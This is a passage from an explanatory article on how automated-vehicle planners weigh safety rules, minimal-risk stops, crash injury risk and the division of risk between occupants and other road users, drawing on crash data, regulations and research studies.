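A planner using this rulebook would cross the line, because the paths differ on the first rule. Under CIRL's reward, as Knox and colleagues read it, two seconds in the oncoming lane carry a larger penalty than hitting a pedestrian. When the rules are ranked, no amount of time over the line can outweigh an injury. If a lorry were coming the other way, crossing the line could kill the passengers, and braking would do better on the first rule.

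UN Regulation 157 contains such an exception, allowing a car to cross a lane marking to avoid an imminent collision if doing so is at least as safe as braking, both for its occupants and for other road users. The car must have sensors covering its front, sides and rear, and must not cause another collision or force a driver in the other lane to brake harder than they can manage.

Breaking a rule for convenience is harder to justify. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 specialists about an automated car stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The car's passenger had an important meeting, and the oncoming lane was empty, but solid double yellow lines prohibited overtaking. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about obeying the law. They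 also considered efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Suryana and colleagues used the interviews to develop a framework that allows limited rule-breaking when strict obedience would undermine important values and there are good enough reasons for it.

The strict ranking in the table would keep the car behind the cyclist as long as the solid lines lasted, because following the cyclist injures nobody and breaks only the rule about progress, which ranks last. To permit overtaking, a designer would have to rank progress above the rule about solid lines or write an exception, perhaps for an empty lane with a long clear view. The interviews offer some support for an exception, but they record the opinions of a small group, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and don't show whether cars that followed such a rule would have fewer crashes.

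Rankings also have a problem with small differences. Suppose one route has a 1-in-10-million risk of injury and another has a risk of 1.1 in 10 million but is ten minutes faster. A car that strictly ranks safety above speed will always pick the slower route. To avoid this, designers can treat small differences in risk as ties, but then they have to decide how small. A tolerance of 1 in 100 million would let the car accept that much extra risk to save ten minutes, which brings back the trade-off between time and danger that the ranking was supposed to remove.

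The top rule needs a precise definition too. It could refer to injuries, collisions or mathematically defined safe distances, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It also has to specify whose injuries count, and the EU's ban on prioritising occupants over other people limits the choice.

### Why regulators require a stop

When a car can no longer drive as intended, the rules usually require it to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping. Under Regulation 157, the system first asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it waits at least ten seconds and then begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". After a severe failure, it can begin the manoeuvre at once. The car must stop in the place that reduces risk the most, but if it can't change lanes by itself, it must stop in its own lane. The regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre,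 presumably because stopping in a fast lane is dangerous.

The regulation requires a stop when the driver isn't responding or something has failed badly, because the alternative is to keep moving without anyone competent in control. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Stopping Fails* that the aim is to reduce movement, since a car that moves less has fewer chances to hit something. They agree that a car should stop as soon as possible if, for example, bad weather has degraded its sensors, but they point out that this assumes other traffic can adapt to a stationary car.

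The wording of the rules may be becoming less demanding. A proposed amendment to the new UN regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Mitigating a risk means reducing it, which is easier than making it as low as possible.

### When pulling over does harm

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres underneath it. Tandon and colleagues note in their survey that the dragging was not fully disclosed at first. In November Cruise recalled its cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

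Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, because a car at the kerb is less likely to be hit again. In this case, the car should have stayed where it was until someone had checked underneath. Let *u* be the probability that someone is trapped, *D* the harm from dragging them, and *R* the expected harm from staying in the lane. Moving is the better choice only if

$$uD<R$$

*R* is large when a car is on a motorway with passengers aboard. The Cruise car was empty and on a city street, so staying put would have done little harm beyond blocking the lane. A fixed rule, whether to pull over or to stay put, depends on neither *u* nor *R*. A rule to stay put would leave passengers in a motorway lane after a minor scrape, even if the car had detected that nobody was underneath.

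### When many cars stop at once

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Robotaxis stopped in the road and obstructed traffic, forcing human drivers to swerve around them, according to Tandon and colleagues. Waymo, whose cars were involved, later explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

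Asking for help and waiting is cautious behaviour for one car, and would probably pass a test with one car and one dark traffic light. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and usually receive 20, so cars wait only a few seconds. If 300 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, the staff fall 2,000 requests behind, and the last car waits about 20 minutes in the road. A developer who scored each car separately would not find this problem, because it depends on how many cars make the same decision.

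Similar incidents had happened before the power cut. Tandon and colleagues list 11 incidents from reports dated 2022 to 2026. In one, in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not move. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew.

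The survey can't show how often stopping goes wrong. Tandon and colleagues took their cases from news reports, public hearings and city documents, which are unlikely to include cases in which a car stopped safely and nobody complained. They describe the sample as small and note that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. The 11 summaries mostly concern blocked traffic and delays to emergency services, and none describes an injury to a passenger in a stopped car.

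### What stopping in a live lane means for the people inside

The danger to passengers depends on how fast the traffic is moving and how soon drivers can see the stopped car. Suppose a taxi stops just after a bend, and a lorry comes round the bend at 80 km/h, 60 metres away. The lorry driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s². The lorry needs 83 metres to stop, so it hits the taxi at about 54 km/h. If the lorry weighs ten times as much as the taxi, as in the first section's example, the taxi's delta-v is about 49 km/h. From 50 km/h, the lorry would stop in 40 metres, before reaching the taxi.

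Time also matters. If *n* vehicles a minute approach in the taxi's lane, it waits there for *T* minutes, and each vehicle has a small probability *p* of failing to stop or go round, the chance of a collision is roughly

$$P\approx nTp$$

Suppose ten vehicles a minute approach the stopped taxi, and 1 in 100,000 fails to avoid it. Over a ten-minute wait, the chance of a crash is about 1 in 1,000. If driving slowly to the next lay-by with a faulty sensor carries a crash risk of 1 in 5,000, and the crashes would be equally severe, stopping is five times as dangerous for the passengers. If someone could move the taxi within a minute, the risk of stopping would fall to 1 in 10,000, and stopping would be safer.

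These numbers are invented, and a car with a serious fault may be unable to estimate its own risk of crashing. But the calculation shows why an objective that gives the full score for stopping can lead to the wrong decision. The car would score the same whether it stopped at the kerb or in the fast lane, and whether help was one minute away or twenty.

Tandon and colleagues suggest several ways to get stopped cars moving again, including guidance from remote staff, remote driving, and software that interprets police officers' instructions. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, but only under controlled conditions, without the smoke or bad weather that often accompany an emergency. Remote driving depends on a fast and reliable network connection.

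## Does avoiding or softening an impact protect the occupants?

When a car can no longer avoid a crash, UN Regulation 157 requires it to make the crash less severe. To turn that duty into an objective, developers need a number for severity. A planner can't observe how badly the people inside will be hurt, so developers use a measurable proxy for injury. Kolk, Tomasch and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of a momentum based impact model* that engineers often judge active safety systems, such as automatic braking, by the crashes they avoid or by how much they reduce impact speed. Delta-v, the change in a car's velocity during the impact, is more closely related to injury than either of these, but it can still favour the wrong manoeuvre.

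### From delta-v to injury

An injury-risk curve gives the chance of an injury at each delta-v. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted such curves for NHTSA using crash records from 2010 to 2015. For frontal crashes, the chance that an occupant suffers at least a serious injury (grade 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, or death) is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,6.9774-0.1620D}}$$

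where *D* is delta-v in miles per hour. The table gives values from this curve and from the matching curves for moderate injury and death.

| Delta-v in a frontal crash | At least a moderate injury | At least a serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 32 km/h | 11% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 48 km/h | 34% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 64 km/h | 68% | 38% | 6% |

The risk of serious injury rises so steeply with speed that the number of collisions is a poor guide to injury. One crash at 48 km/h carries as much risk of serious injury as about 23 crashes at 16 km/h. If a new policy caused 20 extra crashes at 16 km/h for every crash at 48 km/h it prevented, it would score far worse on collision counts but cause slightly fewer serious injuries.

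In the recurring example of the taxi that a lorry hits from behind at a red light, the taxi's delta-v is about 49 km/h. The curve for rear-end crashes gives each passenger a 7% chance of at least a serious injury at that delta-v. This figure is uncertain because most rear-end crashes in the records were mild, so the curve has little data at that level.

Wang lists other weaknesses in the records. They cover only crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, so the curves may overstate the danger of mild crashes. The records also lack injury grades for people in vehicles more than ten years old, and many have no delta-v.

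### Why impact speed misleads

In the first section's example, hitting a parked car of equal weight at 54 km/h produced half the delta-v of hitting a rigid wall at the same speed. On the frontal curve, the occupants' risk of serious injury is 1.4% for the parked car and 18% for the wall. A planner that minimised impact speed would hit the wall at 50 km/h rather than the parked car at 54, which would raise the risk about ninefold.

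What the car hits therefore matters as much as how fast it is going. In *Young adults in motor vehicle collisions in Norway*, a heavy collision partner multiplied the odds of at least a moderate injury by 5.78. (The odds are the chance of an injury divided by the chance of no injury.)

The manoeuvres available to a car may also differ little in impact speed. In *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes*, Galloway (2023) simulated an automated car that meets another vehicle at an intersection, too close to avoid it by braking alone. In each of 42 set-ups, Galloway tested 50 paths, ranging from full braking in a straight line to braking with hard steering either way. Some of the paths with the most steering missed the other vehicle. Among the paths that hit it, the impact speed was similar whichever way the car steered, as long as the car reacted at the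 same moment. But steering changed the direction of the force on the occupants, which also affects injury risk.

### Same delta-v, different injuries

The front of a car has rails and crumple zones that absorb energy before it reaches the occupants, but the side has little more than a door. According to *Principles and Methods for Evidence-Based Quantification of the Effect of Seat Belt* use in court cases, seat belts give no substantive protection to someone sitting on the side that is hit, because they don't stop the body moving towards the door and window.

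In frontal crashes, occupants' injuries depend heavily on the belt and airbag. In *Preliminary injury risk estimation for occupants involved in frontal crashes*, Qiu, Su and colleagues (2020) ran 84 simulations of a car hitting a wall at 30 to 80 km/h. At the same delta-v, an unbelted dummy had much worse head and chest injuries than a belted one, and the gap widened with speed. Airbag timing hardly mattered up to 20 milliseconds after impact, but later deployment made injuries worse, especially to the head.

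Age affects how well a person withstands a given impact. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, cites an analysis of fatal American crashes in which a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the other vehicle. *Predictive Factors of the Fatality of Motor Vehicle Passengers* examined people who were at least moderately injured in an impact on the side of the car opposite their seat. Each additional year of age raised their odds of death by 2.9%, which compounds to about a fourfold increase in the odds over 50 years.

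Delta-v also describes only one impact at a time. Suppose a van clips a taxi, giving it a delta-v of 16 km/h, and the taxi then spins into a barrier, with a delta-v of 48 km/h. On the frontal curve, the chance of serious injury is 0.5% for the first impact and 11% for the second. Before the taxi hits the barrier, its airbags may already have fired and its passengers may be out of position. If the drive ends at the first collision, the reward leaves out nearly all of this risk.

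### Brake or swerve?

Suppose a car drifts over the centre line towards a robotaxi of the same weight, and the taxi can't stop in time. If the taxi brakes in a straight line, they collide head-on at a closing speed of 90 km/h. If it swerves as it brakes, the other car hits its side at a closing speed of 72 km/h. Assuming the cars move together after the collision, each car's delta-v is half the closing speed.

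NHTSA's curves include one for frontal crashes but none for side impacts. The Norwegian study offers a rough way to fill the gap, since a side impact there multiplied the odds of at least a moderate injury by 3.38. Applying that factor to the frontal curve for moderate injury gives

$$\frac{p_{side}}{1-p_{side}}=3.38\,e^{-4.9429+0.1425D}$$

| Manoeuvre | Collisions | Closing speed | Delta-v | Chance of at least a moderate injury |
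|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight, frontal impact | 1 | 90 km/h | 45 km/h | 28% |
| Brake and swerve, side impact | 1 | 72 km/h | 36 km/h | 37% |

Collision count rates the two manoeuvres equally, and both closing speed and delta-v favour swerving, yet swerving is more likely to injure the passengers. On these figures, a side impact is the safer choice only if it reduces delta-v by at least

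$$\frac{\ln 3.38}{0.1425}\approx 8.5\text{ mph}\approx 14\text{ km/h}$$

and here the reduction is only 9 km/h.

The result depends heavily on the factor of 3.38, which comes from data on young adults, is adjusted for crush depth rather than delta-v, and is averaged over occupants on both sides of the car. If the true factor were below 2.2, swerving would be safer.

It also depends on who is in the taxi. Going without a seat belt multiplied the odds of injury by 3.28 in the Norwegian study. If that applied to the head-on crash, an unbelted passenger's risk would rise to about 56%. In a side impact next to the passenger's seat, where a belt does little, the risk would stay near 37%, so swerving would become the better choice. (This overstates the change somewhat, because the frontal curve already includes some unbelted people.)

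Swerving may also avoid the crash. If the chance of that is more than one in four, the overall risk of injury falls below 28%, and swerving is better even for passengers wearing belts.

### Adding up the possible outcomes

To compare a likely moderate crash with a possible severe one, a planner can use expected severity. Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, proposed what he called a primitive form of this objective:

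$$f(X)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)\,P(x\mid X)$$

Here *X* is the set of outcomes that could follow from one path, *s(x)* is the severity of outcome *x*, and *P(x | X)* is the probability of *x* if the car takes that path. The car computes *f* for every path it could take and follows the one with the lowest value.

In Goodall's example, a bus veers into the path of an automated car on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus returns to its own lane, squeezing past avoids a crash. Otherwise, only a small part of the car's front hits the bus, which is more dangerous than a full head-on impact.

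Goodall gives no numbers, so suppose the severities are 90 for leaving the bridge, 40 for the head-on crash and 60 for the partial one. If the bus returns with probability *r*, squeezing past has an expected severity of $60(1-r)$, which is lower than 40 only if *r* is above one-third. Goodall considers a return unlikely because the bus has already drifted so far. If so, the car should accept the head-on crash. A planner that minimised the probability of a collision would instead squeeze past, because only that path might avoid one.

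Estimating the probabilities is the hardest part technically, according to Goodall, and setting the severities is the hardest morally, because it means putting death, injury and property damage on one scale. The severities also have to cover people outside the car, and the next section discusses how to weigh harm to them against harm to the occupants.

### Steering by predicted injury

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles*, built a working version of such an objective. (This Wang is at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is not the author of the NHTSA curves.)

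They began with a neural network that predicts a driver's injuries from nine facts: delta-v, the angle of the collision, where each car is hit, the ratio of their weights, the use of belt and airbag, and the driver's age and sex. It learned from 5,942 American crashes between two saloon cars. For any possible crash, it gives the probability of each of four levels of injury. A weighted sum of these probabilities is the injury score:

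$$\psi=\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_k\,p_k$$

The weights $a_k$ reflect how common each level was in the American data. A developer could use official injury prices instead.

As a crash approaches, the program goes through a list of combinations of braking, accelerating and steering. For each one, it computes where and how the cars would collide and predicts the injuries. It then chooses the combination with the lowest score. It repeats this process until the cars collide or miss.

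The researchers tested the program on computer reconstructions of 200 real crashes between human-driven cars. Each car followed its original path until the program took over, between 0.1 and 1 second before the impact. When the program took control of one car half a second before the impact, the injury score was 2.1% to 76.0% lower than with the human drivers, with a median reduction of 29.4%. Automatic emergency braking, which could only slow the car in a straight line, did worse.

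The results were better when the program controlled both cars and they shared their plans by radio. With half a second left, they avoided 55.5% of the crashes. The reduction in injury fell from 64.1% with 0.4 seconds left to 29.0% with 0.3 and 9.1% with 0.2. Robotaxis will mostly meet human drivers for now, so the results for one controlled car are more relevant.

The program reduced injuries mainly by lowering delta-v, the change in a car's velocity during the impact. In one head-on crash, controlling both cars turned the collision into a side impact and cut delta-v from 18 to 4 km/h, and the injury score fell by 93.3%. The simple calculation for the robotaxi would have rated the head-on and side impacts about equal, because it treats every side impact alike, whether the other car strikes a door or glances off a wing.

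But the program sometimes chose an impact with a higher delta-v. In another crash, a car ran through a crossing at about 90 km/h and hit the other car towards the rear. Emergency braking did not activate because the danger wasn't in front. Delta-v was 9.9 km/h when the program controlled both cars without a radio link, and 10.5 km/h with one. With the link, however, the impact was further from the driver, and this version had the lowest injury score of all. A planner that minimised delta-v would have chosen the 9.9 km/h impact. The difference between the two is small, though, and is based on predicted injuries, not observed ones.

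Wang and colleagues counted only the driver's injuries, and this affected where the program let the car be hit. When the cars were about to collide with a 50% overlap on the driver's side, it steered for a full overlap, so that the whole front structure would absorb the energy. When the 50% overlap was on the other side, it reduced the overlap to 25%, which moved the impact further from the driver and towards the front passenger's side. In a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat and a passenger beside it, reducing the overlap could be the wrong choice.

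### Passengers who are already moving

None of the network's nine inputs describes how the driver is sitting, yet a hard manoeuvre moves people before the crash begins. Hwang and Kim (2024), in *Responses of Vehicular Occupants During Emergency Braking and Aggressive Lane-Change Maneuvers*, measured this movement in 27 volunteers, who were either men of average build or small women. The volunteers sat belted and relaxed in the front passenger seat of a minivan on a test track, and did not know when the driver would brake or swerve. Cameras tracked their heads and chests.

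In the braking tests, the driver braked the van as hard as possible from 50 km/h to a stop. The table shows how far the volunteers' heads moved forward on average.

| Seat | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 227 mm | 233 mm |
| Reclined by a further 20 degrees | 371 mm | 282 mm |

Volunteers moved further when reclined but started further back, so their heads came closest to the dashboard when they sat upright. Results varied more when they reclined, because the belt held them less firmly and they kept moving for a second or more. Reclining matters for automated cars because passengers who don't have to drive may prefer it.

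About half a second after braking began, heads in the upright seat had moved almost as far forward as they would go. If a car starts to brake half a second before a crash, its passengers' heads may therefore be about 23 centimetres forward of their normal position when the airbag deploys. Engineers design belts and airbags for people sitting in a normal posture, and Hwang and Kim warn that people in other postures may face a higher risk of injury.

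The car should still brake, even if braking moves its occupants out of position. Half a second of braking at 8 m/s² takes about 14 km/h off the car's speed. In a crash into a rigid wall, this lowers the odds of serious injury about fourfold on NHTSA's frontal curve, so being out of position would have to raise the odds fourfold to cancel the benefit. If the car hits a parked car of equal weight, braking reduces delta-v by only half as much, and a twofold rise in the odds would cancel the benefit.

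For the lane changes, the van swerved at 70 km/h with the volunteers sitting on the right. They slid towards the door when the van swerved left and towards the middle when it swerved right. Their heads moved 81% further in right swerves, perhaps because people hold themselves back from a nearby door. In left swerves, the shoulder belt carried almost no load until they had moved as far as they would. If another car then hit the right side of the van, a passenger sitting there would already be closer to the point of impact. A planner that used a side-impact curve would probably not account for this, because such curves don't include how people were sitting just before the crash.

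The study did not measure injuries. Only six or seven people took part in each version of the lane-change test, and each went through it three times, so they may have learned what to expect. They also had no reason to fear a crash, and frightened passengers might brace harder. Hwang and Kim conclude that keeping people in a safe position during the manoeuvre would be more efficient than designing restraints for every position they might end up in. A belt that tightened before the car braked or swerved might hold them in a safe position.

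### Where the estimates can go wrong

Computing time is a minor problem. Wang and colleagues' network takes about three milliseconds per prediction, during which a car at 54 km/h travels less than five centimetres. Deciding when to hand control to the program is harder. The program does most good when it acts early, but the earlier it acts, the less certain the crash is. A car that swerved into a "less harmful" crash a second in advance might hit someone who would otherwise have got out of the way. The test could not measure how often this would happen, because all 200 cases were real crashes, with no near misses. Developers face the same trade-off when they set a threshold for braking.

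Small errors in what the car detects can also change the injury risk it calculates. Galloway drove a test car on a closed road, measured how far its sensors misplaced another vehicle, and put the typical errors into the simulations. The errors hardly affected the impact speed. They changed the calculated risk mainly by altering the direction of the force. Galloway gives the example of a car that predicts a front-to-front impact but hits the other vehicle in the side.

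The crash data lack some of the cases a planner needs. Wang and colleagues trained their network only on single collisions between saloon cars, which excludes lorries, rollovers and second impacts. Severe injuries were also rare in the data, so the researchers had to add extra examples. The network predicted the correct injury level, out of four, in 81.9% of cases. Qiu and colleagues compared their model, which uses only delta-v, belt use and airbag timing, with 37 real crashes. It matched the actual injuries in 27, overestimated them in eight and underestimated them in two.

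Crash-test dummies can't easily fill these gaps. They behave like people only when the force comes directly from the front or side, according to Chalmers' *Development of Implementable Omni-Directional Chest, Spine and Head Injury Criteria*, a Swedish research project. A car that swerves and brakes at once is likely to crash at an angle in between. *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes*, by McMurry, Cormier and colleagues, presents a single statistical model for impacts from any direction. Waymo has published the paper on its website, and Galloway used this model to estimate injuries in the simulations.

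Different measures of head injury can give very different risks for the same head movement. *Reconstructing Real-World Vehicle Side-Impact Accidents to Computationally Investigate Far-Side Occupant Injury Risk* (2026) simulated real crashes for people on the far side of the car from the impact. A standard measure based on the head's acceleration put the risk of serious head injury below 2% in every case. Another, based on the head's rotation, put the risk of serious brain injury above 50% in 11 of them. A planner would therefore rate those 11 crashes as low or high risk depending on which measure its designers had chosen.

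When a car chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted injury risk, that prediction tends to be too low. Suppose ten manoeuvres all carry a true risk of 20%, and each prediction is equally likely to be five percentage points too high or too low. At least one prediction will almost certainly be 15%. The car will choose that manoeuvre and appear to have reduced the risk by a quarter, although the true risk is still 20%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too favourable for this reason, and suggest using one model to choose the manoeuvre and a separate one to evaluate it.

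The car may also have little information about its passengers. Galloway assumed that everyone was a 40-year-old man wearing a seat belt. If age multiplied the risk equally in every kind of crash, it would not change which manoeuvre was safest for any one passenger. Seat belt use can change this, as in the brake-or-swerve example, and so can where a passenger sits when the impact is from the side. Sensors in the seats and buckles could detect both. Goodall suggests that cameras could also estimate people's age and sex, but expects that many would find this disturbing.

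## Whom does the objective protect when risk has to be divided?

Wang and colleagues' program, described in the previous section, considered only the driver's injuries when choosing how to steer. That can work when every possible manoeuvre endangers only the people in the car. But sometimes one manoeuvre endangers the passengers and another endangers a cyclist or the driver of a smaller car, and the objective then has to specify how much each person's injury counts.

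### How a collision divides the change in speed

When two road users collide and move off together, the lighter one undergoes the larger change in velocity. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the delta-v of road user A as

$$\Delta v_A=u\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B},\qquad u^2=v_A^2+v_B^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha$$

Here *m* and *v* are the masses and speeds of the two road users, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Their relative speed is *u*, which equals A's speed if B is standing still and the sum of their speeds in a head-on collision. The fraction gives A's share.

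| Collision | Delta-v of a 2,000 kg car | Delta-v of the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still | 1.8 km/h | 48.2 km/h |
| Car meets a 10,000 kg lorry head-on, each at 50 km/h | 83.3 km/h | 16.7 km/h |

If the pedestrian stepped out in front of the car and the only way round led into the lorry's path, an objective that counted only the occupants' injuries would favour hitting the pedestrian, even if the lorry would probably miss the car. On NHTSA's frontal injury curve, the occupants' chance of a serious injury is about 0.1% if the car hits the pedestrian and 80% if it hits the lorry. Hitting the pedestrian for certain would therefore score better than any swerve with more than a 1-in-700 chance of hitting the lorry.

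The answer changes if everyone's injuries count equally. If the pedestrian has a hypothetical 50% chance of serious injury and the car carries one passenger, swerving is better as long as the chance of meeting the lorry is below about 62%. With two passengers, the limit falls to 31%, because the swerve puts two people in danger.

An occupant-only objective also favours hitting small cars over large ones. If a 2,000 kg self-driving car can't avoid a head-on collision at a closing speed of 50 km/h, its delta-v is 25 km/h against another 2,000 kg car but only 16.7 km/h against a 1,000 kg car, whose delta-v would be 33.3 km/h. With one person in each vehicle, hitting the small car instead of the large one lowers the risk of serious injury to the self-driving car's occupant from 1.1% to 0.5%, but raises the expected number of serious injuries across both vehicles from 0.023 to 0.031.

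Adding up delta-v instead of injuries would not solve this, because the two vehicles' values always add up to the closing speed, so the objective would give both collisions the same score.

### Three ways to add up risk

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that tries to share risk fairly. For each candidate path, it estimates every road user's risk, meaning their expected harm from a collision. A neural network predicts where everyone might go, and the planner uses these predictions to get the collision probabilities. Harm is a number between 0 and 1, based on the chance of at least a serious injury in American crash records. The researchers fitted separate harm formulas for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, and left out age, sex and property damage.

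The planner may take a path whose risk exceeds the acceptable maximum only if no better path exists. In ordinary driving it also weighs comfort and progress, but when no acceptable path remains, it weighs only risk, so a penalty for hard braking can't count against an emergency stop.

Three terms determine how the planner compares the risks. For *n* people with risks $R_i$ and possible harms $H_i$, they are

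$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j| \qquad J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, and $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two people. $J_M$ depends on the worst harm that anyone might suffer, regardless of its probability, so it can be far larger than the other two terms. Raising the exponent γ above 1 shrinks it.

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a taxi with one passenger. If the taxi brakes in its lane, it has a 20% chance of hitting the cyclist. If it swerves, it has a 10% chance of hitting an oncoming car with one person inside.

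| | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.01 × 20% = 0.002 | 0.6 × 10% = 0.06 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.5 × 20% = 0.10 | 0 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 0.6 × 10% = 0.06 |
| Average risk | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| Average difference | 0.067 | 0.040 |
| Worst harm, with γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Braking scores better than swerving under an occupant-only objective, and also on the average and worst-case terms. Swerving scores better on the equality term, because braking leaves the cyclist with nearly all the risk. If the planner gives the three terms equal weight, braking has the lower total when the exponent γ is 1 (0.60 against 0.68), but swerving has the lower total when γ is 10 (0.086 against 0.102). Changing γ from 1 to 10 therefore raises the passenger's risk from 0.2% to 6%.

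The equality term can also make the passenger less safe without helping anyone. Suppose a pedestrian has a risk of 0.10 and the passenger has none. The average is 0.05 and the difference is 0.10, for a total of 0.15. A path that raised the passenger's risk to 0.10 and left the pedestrian's unchanged would have a lower total, 0.10. Philosophers call this levelling down. With these formulas, it can occur whenever one person has a lower risk than everyone else, unless the average has at least twice the weight of the equality term. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests as an example, and leave the final values to public debate.

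A fourth term gives less weight, but never zero, to the risk faced by people who are responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian who crosses against a red light. In a rear-end collision, the vehicle behind is responsible, so the risk to a lorry driver who failed to stop for the waiting taxi would count for less than the risk to the taxi's passengers. This favours the passengers more than NAVSIM's fault rule, which doesn't count the collision at all.

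The safety of people in motor vehicles also counts for slightly less, however well they behave, because heavy, fast vehicles bring most of the danger to the road. It is less clear why this should apply to a robotaxi passenger, who isn't driving. Responsibility is hard to judge in other cases too. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software may be unable to tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

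They tested the fair planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group, the fair and selfish planners both lowered risk for everyone compared with the standard planner. The occupants' risk was similar under the fair and selfish planners, but the fair planner put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk. It shifted some risk to the occupants, but this increase was smaller than the reduction for pedestrians and cyclists.

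The harm done in the simulated accidents mostly followed this pattern, although the fair and selfish planners did similar harm to some people outside the car. The researchers attribute this similarity to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The tests left out the responsibility term because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

### Training a policy to count other people

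Li and Okhrin trained a driving policy using the same harm formula and the first three terms, along with the reward that tolerates so many crashes. They trained it on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings and tested it on 75 others. Their "ethical" cost gives equal weight to average risk, equality and worst-case harm. Their "selfish" cost counts only the risk to the automated car, which stands in for its occupants.

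One of their algorithms subtracts the cost from the reward. The table shows its average predicted risks, with the spread after each ± sign.

| Training objective | Risk to the occupants' side | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.082 ± 0.054 | 0.398 ± 0.177 |
| Reward and selfish cost | 0.040 ± 0.012 | 0.164 ± 0.112 |
| Reward and ethical cost | 0.045 ± 0.015 | 0.158 ± 0.135 |

Adding either cost roughly halved the occupants' predicted risk and reduced other people's by about 60%. Including a risk cost made much more difference than whose risk it counted, probably because both sides' risks include the same probability of a collision, so a car that avoids collisions protects everyone. In one test scene, another driver turned into the car's path although the car had right of way. The policy trained only on the reward hit the other car, while Li and Okhrin's main system gave way.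 The two costs conflict mainly when the car has to choose whom to put in danger.

The main system, EthicAR, keeps the cost below a limit instead of subtracting it from the reward. It is also trained more on rare, risky moments. Without this extra training, the cost was near zero in most training steps, and the policy did not learn to stay within the limit.

| Cost limit | Occupants' side, selfish | Occupants' side, ethical | Others, selfish | Others, ethical |
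|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.041 ± 0.014 | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.071 ± 0.074 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 ± 0.023 | 0.031 ± 0.017 | 0.157 ± 0.131 | 0.088 ± 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 ± 0.011 | 0.031 ± 0.012 | 0.119 ± 0.116 | 0.099 ± 0.076 |

Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting other people also makes the car safer. Their results support this at the two lower limits, but at a limit of 1.0 the selfish cost gave the occupants a lower risk. They also tested two simpler versions of EthicAR at each limit. Counting those and the algorithm in the first table, the ethical cost gave the occupants a lower risk in only four of ten comparisons, and other people a lower risk in five.

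Keeping the ethical cost below 0.6 may also require more careful driving than keeping the selfish cost below 0.6, because the ethical cost includes other people's risk and the worst possible harm. If so, EthicAR's occupants may have been safer at the lower limits just because the car was more cautious.

### Why predicted risk is not evidence about injuries

Most of the differences between the ethical and selfish costs are small compared with the spreads. In the first table, the occupants' risks differ by 0.005, while the spreads are 0.012 and 0.015. A real difference in the averages is still possible, but showing it would require comparing the policies scenario by scenario, over repeated training runs. Under the selfish cost, EthicAR's occupants had a higher predicted risk at the strictest limit than at the loosest, which also suggests random variation, because a stricter limit should lower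 their risk.

The predicted probabilities are rough as well. Li and Okhrin's program first checks whether the car's outline would overlap the other road user's most likely position. If not, it sets the probability of a collision to zero, even for a near miss. If the outlines do overlap, the probability is

$$P=e^{-D^2/2}$$

where *D* is the distance between the two, measured relative to the uncertainty of the prediction. At the same physical distance, a less certain prediction therefore gives a higher probability. In one left turn, the policy trained only on the reward came within 0.4 seconds of a collision and had a predicted risk of 0.7, but it did not crash. For pedestrians and cyclists, the program used their actual future movements with random errors added, and no real car has that information.

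The harm formula is also unreliable for gentle impacts. With the coefficients that Li and Okhrin list, before any adjustment for where the car is hit, a collision with no change in velocity has a harm of

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{4.457}}\approx 0.011$$

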